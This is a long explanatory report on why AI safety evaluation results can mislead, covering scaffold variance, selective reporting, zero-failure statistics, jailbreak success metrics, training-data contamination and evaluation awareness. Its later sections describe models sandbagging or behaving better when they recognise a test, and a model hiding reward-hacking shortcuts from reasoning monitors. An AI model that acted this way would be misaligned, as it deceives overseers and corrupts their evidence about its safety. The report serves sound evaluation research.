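σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold))

The estimates compare the variance in ability that models keep from one scaffold to another with the variance due to particular models suiting particular scaffolds. A value of 1 means that results agree across all scaffolds. The estimates ranged from 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research from its code, to 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites. With many tasks, 0.151 would mean that the fit between model and scaffold accounts for more than five times as much variance as general ability. Both estimates are rough because each test used only two or three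 scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

Rankings of complete systems, each a model plus its scaffold, are very reliable in the same data (0.935 to 0.994). So a developer can have good evidence about its product but poor evidence about the model inside it. The model often matters more for a release decision, because an attacker who gets access to it can build a different scaffold.

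### A safety claim that reverses

Suppose Singh's math test measured a dangerous skill, and a developer had promised to add safeguards if its model scored 0.5 or more. Under the strict rule, the model scores 0.232, and the developer announces that the model is well below the threshold. Under the flexible rule, the same answers score 0.566, and the developer has to add safeguards.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points for the lower score and 1.6 for the higher one, so both results look precise. Someone who reran the test with the strict rule would get about 0.232 again and might report that the result had been replicated.

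Publishing the number of responses in which the strict rule found no answer would have been enough to raise doubts. There were 617 such responses out of 1,000. If all 617 were correct, the model would have 232 + 617 = 849 correct answers. A reader who knew how many answers were unreadable could say only that the score was between 0.232 and 0.849, which doesn't support a claim that it is below 0.5. A reviewer who had the responses could settle the matter by grading them again. Another extractor in Singh's project found correct answers in 336 of the 617.

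### Why low scores need more support

It is harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can, even when the tests are equally careful. A tester can show ability with one fair harness in which the model succeeds, but showing inability requires grounds to believe that the model would fail in every harness a likely attacker could build.

Harness faults make this worse because most of them lower the score. A truncated answer, a rejected dollar sign or a failed request turns a success into a failure. Some faults raise scores, as Gemma-4's 100% shows, but they seem to be less common. A developer advertising its model's abilities will notice a score that is too low and look for the cause, but it has less reason to look when the low score supports the case for release.

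McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models larger token budgets, summaries of their earlier work and repeated attempts. Larger budgets substantially raised scores in several fields, including hacking and mathematics. The researchers also found that scores from a fixed budget can understate ability more as models improve. A developer that keeps its budget constant to compare successive models may therefore underestimate its newest model the most.

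The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on whether the developers' elicitation would match the efforts of the attackers they worry about. One developer's policy scored 75% on this point because the developer promised to match attackers' resources and listed techniques such as further training and multi-agent setups. The policy lost marks because the developer did not specify what resources it assumed attackers have.

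Nobody can try every harness, and an elaborate scaffold built by experts may exaggerate what a novice could do, so a developer has reason to narrow its claim. It can state the attacker's assumed budget and skill, test up to that level, and show whether the score is still rising when testing stops. In Verma's math test, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven of 1,319 final answers and did not improve accuracy. A flat curve like this is good evidence that the token limit is no longer limiting the score, though a different scaffold or further training might still raise it.

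Scores on tests of behavior do not shift in a consistent direction like this. Map-reduce made Opus look more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so, and a reviewer could not have predicted which way a new model's score would move. For these tests, Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration they intend to deploy.

### Remedies and their limits

Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "harness card" that lists details such as tools, budgets, retry rules and output checks. Written descriptions may not be enough. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of eight tests and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. According to the CyberMetric paper, the model picks its words partly at random, but the released program in effect always picks the most probable word. For one model, this difference switched 274 of 500 answers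 between correct and incorrect. Publishing the program that actually ran avoids such conflicts, but readers must still judge whether the settings suited the model.

If a developer keeps a model's raw output, a reviewer can easily regrade it with different extraction and scoring rules, and any change in the score must come from the new rules. But regrading cannot recover an answer that the model was stopped from writing. The official harness for RedSage-Bench stops the model at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 produces before giving any answer, so its stored responses are empty. Running the model again without that stop raised its score by 85.9 points.

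A more flexible rule can also introduce errors. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a strict rule failed to read 266 of 1,119 stored answers from one model, while a flexible rule read all of them. But the flexible rule takes the last number it finds, which may be an intermediate result, and it can change a grade that the strict rule got right. Verma recommends checking any rule against a hand-graded sample.

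Stored runs can also show how an agent would have done with less money or fewer steps. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this for security agents by applying lower budgets to completed runs. The method can't show how an agent would have done with a higher budget, because a run that stopped at its limit doesn't reveal what the agent would have done next. It also assumes that agents don't pace themselves to the budget they are given. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* slightly supports this assumption, since its agent passed all four runs when the instructions still mentioned a smaller budget than the software allowed.

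**Testing in several harnesses.** Adding tasks is a poor substitute for adding harnesses. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.1 on their 0-to-1 scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models in two harnesses, with everything else held constant. Adding harnesses can be expensive, but a developer can offset the cost by spending less on tasks. Hardy and colleagues studied nine tests that cost more than $47,000 to run in full, and estimate that a more even spread of tasks would have been about as reliable for $19,000.

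Parupudi proposes giving a range of scores instead of one number, but someone then has to decide which harnesses to include. Verma's four ways of scoring MMLU span 56 points, but only 2 points without the broken one. A developer could also lower an average by including harnesses in which the model does badly. An inability argument should therefore rest on the highest score from any fair harness, and the developer should explain why it excluded any harness that gave a higher score. The highest of several noisy scores will tend to be slightly too high, which errs on the side of caution.

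## How can true results add up to a misleading report?

A report can mislead even when every score in it is correct, if the developer ran many tests and published only the results that suited it. This is called *selective reporting*, and it doesn't require dishonesty. A team that chooses its prompt or grading rule after seeing the results will tend to choose one that makes the results look good.

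The team can choose which variant of the model to report, which tests and attack methods to use, which rivals to compare it with, how to measure success and when to stop testing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that AI experiments offer far more of these choices than experiments on people, because researchers can combine prompts, models, temperatures and rules for reading answers in so many ways. Extra runs also cost almost nothing, so researchers can easily try another combination.

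In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeatedly sent a model the same harmful requests without changing the wording. The measured success rate depended heavily on how they scored the answers. It was 100% when they checked only for typical refusal phrases, 50% when a second model graded what the answers contained, and 42% in an informal manual review. The researchers also found that a change of procedure could move the same family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom, so a developer that tests its model only against "the strongest known attack" may have picked a weak one.

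### The best of ten scores

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and tests each one on 200 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 points, so some variants will score above 50% by luck. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. If the developer publishes only the best score, that score will on average be about 5.4 points above the true accuracy.

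| Variants tested | Average gain, in standard errors | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 8.0 |

The calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent. If the variants all answer the same 200 questions, their errors are partly shared and the gain is smaller. A longer test also reduces the gain, but the developer needs four times as many questions to halve it.

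The same arithmetic applies in reverse to an inability argument, where a lower score looks safer. If ten variants all have a true score of 52% and the danger threshold is 50%, the lowest of the ten measured scores will average about 46.6%, which is below the threshold.

Error bars don't correct for reporting only the best of several scores. A 95% interval around a single score misses the true value 5% of the time. If the developer puts the same interval around the best score from ten variants, it misses about 22% of the time (1 − 0.975¹⁰), almost always because the score is too high. Readers can widen the interval to allow for this, but only if they know there were ten variants.

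Choosing which measures to report has a similar effect. If a new safeguard does nothing, and its developer checks 20 independent measures that each have a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" change.

### Hidden entries on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of this kind of selection in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers privately tested many variants there and then published a score for only one. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including the leaderboard for images. Google had ten.

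To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the effect, but they report the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

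LMArena disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objecting that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much the researchers had assumed scores would vary. In LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, testing 50 variants added about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage would shrink to zero as new votes came in. An accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes between picking a variant that people really prefer, which is a proper use of a leaderboard, and picking one that scored well by luck. LMArena also denied favoring large companies and wrote that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for.

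The test with identical copies is weaker evidence than it looks, because each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% margins, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But with margins that wide, the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would start out about 21 points too high, nearly twice LMArena's figure. The advantage from luck is probably modest, and largest just after release, when a new model gets the most attention.

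LMArena promised that if more than ten variants were in private testing at once, it would mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived after release. The new votes will correct the winner's score, but readers still won't learn how the other variants did. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

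### What "no failures" can support

The most attractive safety test result to publish is often one with no failures. If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures. A model with no failures in 100 trials could still fail about 3% of the time.

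Medical researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence of harm from treatments, warns that "zero events" does not mean a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI and calculates how often an unsafe model would pass. The table gives the chance of a clean result for three test sizes. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

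| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Existing tests can provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, so Kaur does not conclude that clean results are worthless. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

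Rare failures matter because popular models answer so many requests. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests would almost certainly pass AdvBench, but would fail about 10,000 times in a billion requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behavior, even if that probability is tiny, and track how the highest probability found so far rises as they add queries. From this trend they could forecast failures for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

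The 3/*n* bound also fails if the developer chooses when to stop testing. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and a tester runs batches of 100 trials until one has no failures. Each batch has a 37% chance of being clean, so the tester has a 90% chance of getting at least one clean batch within five attempts. "No failures in 100 trials" would then be true of that batch, but the 3% bound would be invalid, because the tester would probably have found a clean batch even if the model failed more than 3% of the time.

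**The bound does not hold against attackers.** It applies to future requests only if they resemble independent draws from the same source as the test prompts. Ordinary use may come close to this, but attackers look for a prompt that works, then reuse or share it. If one phrasing in a million defeats a model's safeguards, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can succeed every time. Kaur points out that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless someone can justify an assumption linking the test prompts to those in deployment.

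An attacker can also wait until testing is over. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Inderjeet Singh, 2026) simulated this with AI-controlled robots that plan their movements together. The attacker left the robots alone until they had passed a statistical safety test, then started to interfere. In 34 of the next 36 runs, the robots planned to move closer together than a set distance, compared with 9 of 40 runs without interference. A larger test would not have helped, because the attacker did nothing until the test was over.

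Even the test prompts may not be independent, since test makers often write many versions of the same request. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each request and *ρ* measures how similar the model's results are across versions. With 25 versions and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from about 0.6% to 2%. Prompts are even more dependent when a skilled tester adapts each one to the last answer. Kaur argues that 100 such prompts from one expert should count as one trial, and that counting them as 100 is the most likely way for a developer to exaggerate its evidence.

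Readers can make these corrections only if they have the counts. Across nine public disclosures from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful answers, the rate per answer was between 0.2% and 1.2%. The rate per answer matters more to users, because answers are what they receive, but the card doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

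### Selective reporting of safety results

A developer can also mislead by testing only one version of its model. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed what leading companies had published about models with and without their safeguards. Google's tests of dangerous abilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Google noted that the model refused more often than its predecessors but did not give a refusal rate, so readers could not tell whether a low score meant the model lacked the knowledge or refused to share it. Google also let customers retrain Gemini 1.5 on data they chose, which Bowen and colleagues say made the safeguards trivial to remove.

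Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous abilities but did not report how the safeguarded versions did on those tests. OpenAI reported results for both versions of o1. Meta published one sentence on whether Llama 3.1 helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and did not say which version it had tested.

Bowen and colleagues argue that readers need both results because each combination has different implications:

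| | Safeguarded version refuses consistently | Safeguarded version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before the next model |
| **Dangerous ability found without safeguards** | May be safe as a restricted service, but not with public weights | Not safe to release without stronger safeguards |

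If a developer publishes only a high refusal rate, readers can't tell whether the top row or the bottom row applies. The review doesn't show that any company hid a bad result, and it covers models from around 2024. The more recent GPT-6 Astra card, for example, includes "helpful-only" results.

Some companies publish no results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model, and nine of those had one by the day of release. The companies may have tested the others privately, but a reader can't tell whether a company ran no tests or ran them and disliked the results. The results for those 31 models also may not be typical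 of the rest.

Developers can also choose a flattering comparison. McCaslin and colleagues cite an account by L. Chan of companies comparing their new models with competitors' outdated scores. Those scores measured general ability, and McCaslin and colleagues say only that the same could happen with safety results. It would be easy to do, since almost any new model would look well defended next to jailbreak results from before a rival added its latest safeguards.

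### What medicine learned about selective reporting

Like AI developers, drug companies have a conflict of interest because they test products they hope to sell. McCaslin and colleagues recount that in the early 2000s Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx, a new painkiller, for five years before the drug left the market. In that time, many patients took the drug, which put their hearts at risk.

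Medicine's main remedy for selective reporting is *pre-registration*, in which researchers publicly record what they will measure before they run a trial. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only two (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

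The difference is too large to be chance, but Kaplan and Irvin state that their design cannot establish that registration caused it. Every later trial had registered and no earlier trial had, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more closely involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, such as tougher comparisons, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods.

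Their best evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 registered trials in the later group found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. Without registration, the researchers running those trials could have presented that measure as the main outcome, and the share of successful trials might have looked much as it did before 2000.

Registration rules also work only if people follow them. Major medical journals began to require registration in the early 2000s, but *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review covering 5,144 trials, estimates that the registered share rose only from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Registration alone would not have exposed a company that concealed data as Merck did, because outsiders would also have needed the results.

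### Would these remedies work for AI?

*Reproducibility* (2025) recommends pre-registration for AI research and notes that the field's publication venues do not require it. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* asks researchers to fix the model version, settings and exact prompts, disclose any pilot tests, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones.

Disclosing pilot tests matters more in AI than in medicine, because an AI developer can run a test in an afternoon, see the result, and then register the test with a prediction that matches. A large drug trial takes years, so nobody can secretly run it before registering it.

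*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering tests for models that don't exist yet. Its researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered their procedure, including rules for which future models would count, on March 25, 2026. They later applied it to the six eligible models released after that date. This works well for outsiders, but a developer has its own models long before the public does, so it would have to register the plan before it had a version worth testing, ideally with an outside body that records the date.

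A registered plan can contain mistakes. If a developer had committed to an extraction rule that rejects dollar signs, holding it to the plan would preserve the error. A sensible approach is to allow changes but publish the result under both the old and new rules. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a registered audit of academic AI evaluations, lists its departures from its plan. It also committed in advance to what its abstract would say under different possible results, which limits how selectively researchers can describe a finding.

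**A full list of runs**, covering every variant and every attempt, lets readers correct for selection that pre-registration misses. The list could be limited to the tests that the safety claim relies on, because a list of every test from months of training would be too long to be useful. It would include all runs of those tests after the date of the pre-registered plan, even those that crashed or that the developer abandoned.

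A reviewer can't easily tell whether the list is complete. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because Meta tested them on someone else's website. Tests on a developer's own computers leave no public trace, so a reviewer would need either access to the logs or tests run on a system that the developer doesn't control.

Error bars are the easiest remedy, since a developer already has the counts needed to calculate them. They are most useful when a score is near a threshold. A score of 48% on 200 questions has a 95% interval from about 41% to 55%, which does not support a claim that the model is below 50%. But error bars usually cover only sampling error. They don't account for a faulty test harness or for results that the developer left out, so a narrow interval can make a selectively reported score look more trustworthy than it is.

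Pre-registration allows developers to run unplanned tests, but not to present the results as planned ones. This answers the objection that the most valuable safety tests are often unplanned, because a tester who follows up something odd may find a danger that nobody thought to list. The restriction matters much more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If an unplanned test produces working instructions for a weapon, and another tester can reproduce them, the model has the ability. But when a developer runs twenty unplanned tests that find nothing and publishes only the three most impressive, readers learn much less than it seems.

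Exploratory testing can also provide reassurance if the developer shows that its testers would have found a problem. Kaur suggests trying the same procedure on a model known to be dangerous. Suppose a team of testers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by that team is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is dangerous. In Kaur's example of a fixed test for rare failures, about 4,400 prompts without a failure would provide as much evidence. The success rates here are invented for illustration. Kaur notes that developers often build models suitable for such a comparison but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

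Requiring a full list of runs could also discourage exploration. If a company must publish whatever it finds, its lawyers may prefer that it not run exploratory tests. A developer could reduce this risk by first giving exploratory results to a reviewer in confidence, but the reviewer would still have to notice if the exploration stopped.

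## Can a result be reproducible and still wrong?

A test is *valid* to the extent that it measures what its users say it measures, and *reliable* if repeated runs give similar results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a deliberately absurd safety test that counts an answer as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise, so any two reviewers would get the same score, but the score has nothing to do with safety.

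A reproducible test result can mislead in ways that are hard to notice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey by more than 100 experts, cites a study of language models fine-tuned to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still did about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so anyone who reran those tests would have confirmed the reassuring scores.

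A rerun with the same prompts and the same grader will reproduce any faults in them. Vishwarupe and colleagues are therefore only partly right to call missing test materials a failure of validity on the grounds that researchers normally find distorted measurements by reproducing them. Releasing the materials helps mainly because a reviewer can then read the prompts, check the grades and notice faults.

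### What counts as a successful attack?

Developers often support claims about safeguards with an *attack success rate*. This is usually the share of harmful requests that testers got the model to comply with, not the share of individual attempts that succeeded. The rate therefore depends on how many attempts the testers made at each request.

Suppose testers send the same 100 harmful requests to two models. Model A always complies with 10 of them and always refuses the other 90. Model B has a 5% chance of complying each time it receives one of the requests.

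| Definition of success | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The model complies on the first try | 10% | 5% |
| The model complies at least once in 50 tries | 10% | 92% |

Model B looks twice as safe by the first definition and far more dangerous by the second (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). Both rows are correct, and a rerun would give about the same results. The top row is closer to the risk from a casual user who asks once, and the bottom row is closer to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying, so anyone making a claim about safeguards has to specify which risk they mean.

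Published comparisons sometimes mix the two definitions. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one such comparison, in which Huang and colleagues reported that their new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method. But the new method generated 392 answers to each request and in effect succeeded if any of them was harmful, while the older method generated only one. If each answer had even a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one harmful answer in 392 would be almost certain.

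Chouldechova and colleagues sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers very random. It complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent power may have come from repeated attempts.

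A high compliance rate is also weak evidence that a model is dangerous if many of the test requests aren't clearly harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 prompts to violate AI companies' usage policies, and the models they tested complied with between 31% and 52% of them on the first try. One of the prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts on political activities and found only one for which compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless.

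Even with good prompts, the grader can distort a comparison if it makes different mistakes on different models. Let *α* be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the grader correctly flags, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. On average,

measured rate = *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

In an example from the same paper, two models each comply with exactly half of the requests, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. Yet the measured rates average 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, which means the grader flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% of the second model's. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed a similar problem in practice. Their graders often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

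A reviewer who knows the error rates can correct for them by calculating (measured rate − *f*)/(*t* − *f*), which gives 50% for both models. Estimating them requires a hand-graded sample of answers from each model. The grader's overall accuracy isn't enough, as the example shows. OpenAI's finding that Astra refuses far more jailbreak requests than its predecessor also depends on the grader being about equally accurate on both models.

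To detect a mismatched definition, a reviewer needs the rule for success, the number of attempts at each request and, ideally, every answer with its grade. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define success ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code. The researchers ran their own experiments because the stored results were not detailed enough to reanalyze. Disclosure can largely solve these problems, although experts may still disagree about which answers are harmful.

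### Test questions in the training data

*Train-test overlap* is the extent to which a model's training data contain the questions it is later tested on. Overlap can easily happen by accident. Test makers post their questions online or build them from public web pages, and developers then collect this material as training data. A company that runs a model as an online service may also store the test questions researchers send it and train a later model on them.

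According to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI initially reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and said that there was no contamination. Someone outside the company then found that GPT-4 could solve ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones.

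The effect of overlap between training and test data depends on the safety claim. On a test of dangerous abilities, overlap tends to raise the score, which usually makes a developer's claim that its model can't do something more cautious. On a test of refusals, it can make the model look safer than it is. Suppose the training data include 40% of the prompts in a public refusal test, with refusals as the correct answers. The model refuses all of these and 85% of the others, for a score of 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 85% = 91%. Every rerun of the public test will give the same score, from which a reader would expect the model to comply with 9% of similar harmful requests, but it will comply with 15% of new ones.

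Outsiders usually can't measure how much a model's training data overlaps with test questions, because they don't have the training data. Zhang and colleagues checked what the developers of 30 leading models had disclosed by September 2024, and found enough information to judge overlap for nine. Four of the nine had public training data. For the other five, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1, the developers had published an analysis or described how they filtered out test questions. The researchers gave credit for any meaningful figure with a clear method, without judging whether the method was good. Anthropic had published no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google had given too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the 2025 Transparency Index found no major developer that disclosed overlap adequately.

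A reviewer can look for overlap without access to the training data. They can give the model the beginning of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or check whether it assigns a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to a shuffled order, which would suggest that it was trained on the whole file. These methods may miss questions that appeared only a few times in the training data, and Zhang and colleagues warn that they are not robust if a developer has trained its model to avoid revealing that data. Some test makers add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that developers can use to filter the test out of their data, but this filter misses copies of the questions that lack the string.

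Testing a model on questions written after its training data were collected is more convincing, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra on 20 newly disclosed software flaws. If a model does much worse on new questions than on old ones, memorization is a likely cause, though the new questions may simply be harder. The questions also stay new only until the next model is trained. A reviewer who can search the training data may find exact copies but miss translations and paraphrases. So a reviewer with the right access can often detect substantial overlap between the test and the training data, but no method can yet show that there is none.

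### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because the company had installed software that detected test conditions and fully turned on the pollution controls only during tests. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, although it had met the limit in a laboratory. Volkswagen admitted installing the software in September 2015, and later said about 11 million cars worldwide had it.

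A second laboratory repeating the official test would have recorded another pass. The researchers found the problem because they measured the cars in normal use.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected tests, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Test tasks often look artificial. Bengio and colleagues quote reasoning from OpenAI's o3 during a test with unrealistic tasks, in which the model wrote that the tasks "do not make sense" and were possibly "a clue for a policy test".

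Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, partly because models were distinguishing tests from deployment more often. They warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than it would in normal use. Both effects make a model look safer, which strengthens the case for releasing it.

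Evaluation awareness can be measured to some extent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for it in the activations (internal numerical states) of six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, the best signal for distinguishing tests from other prompts had an AUROC above 0.7. This means that if one test prompt and one ordinary prompt are picked at random, the signal is stronger for the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

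The researchers also studied Olmo, a family of models whose makers publish versions from each stage of training. The signal was already present in the base models, before any training to act as an assistant. It grew stronger when the developers fine-tuned the models on example answers, then stayed about the same through the later stages. A developer therefore probably can't prevent evaluation awareness just by changing the last stages of training. But a signal that researchers can read doesn't necessarily affect what the model does. When the researchers artificially changed the signal, the effect on behavior grew with each stage of training. The six models are much smaller than the leading ones, so these figures may not apply to the models that developers make safety claims about.

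Developers now discuss the problem in their own reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) considers whether deception could have distorted its evidence about the model's goals, and discusses the model's "limited capability for subtle reasoning about evaluation". An argument from limited ability gets weaker as models improve. METR, an outside evaluation group, has since raised doubts about Anthropic's alignment assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

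Evaluation awareness could make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of tests. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate. Evaluation awareness also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure would normally support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if the model recognized 90% of the trials, only about 300 could have revealed a failure, and the bound rises to 1%.

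In practice, nobody knows the 90% figure. A reviewer with access to the model's written reasoning can count how often the model mentions being tested, but this gives only a minimum, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. A reviewer with access to the activations can look for a signal like the one in the open-weight models and see what happens when they suppress it, though this may also change other behavior.

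One way to check whether a model behaves the same in tests and in use is to compare test results with records of real use. This works for common behavior, such as flattering users or cheating on programming tasks, but works badly for rare and dangerous behavior, which may not appear in the records until it has done harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, research into what causes models to recognize tests, and whether developers can prevent it, is still at an early stage. For now, there is no reliable way to confirm that a model behaved in a test as it would have in use.

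### Facts about training that only the developer knows

Many reviewers read a model's written reasoning to see whether it cheated on a task, but how much they can conclude depends on how the developer trained the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

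*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase applies to the same shortcuts as the other percentages, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. A reviewer who counted hacking-related terms would have reported a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

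The accident also made reasoning that didn't mention a shortcut weaker evidence that the model had done the task properly. Suppose the model mentions a shortcut only if it has taken one. Then at the start of training, such reasoning was about nine times as likely if the model had done the task properly as if it had cheated (1/0.112). By the end, it was less than three times as likely (1/0.364). A reviewer could read the same text in both cases and have no way to know which ratio applied.

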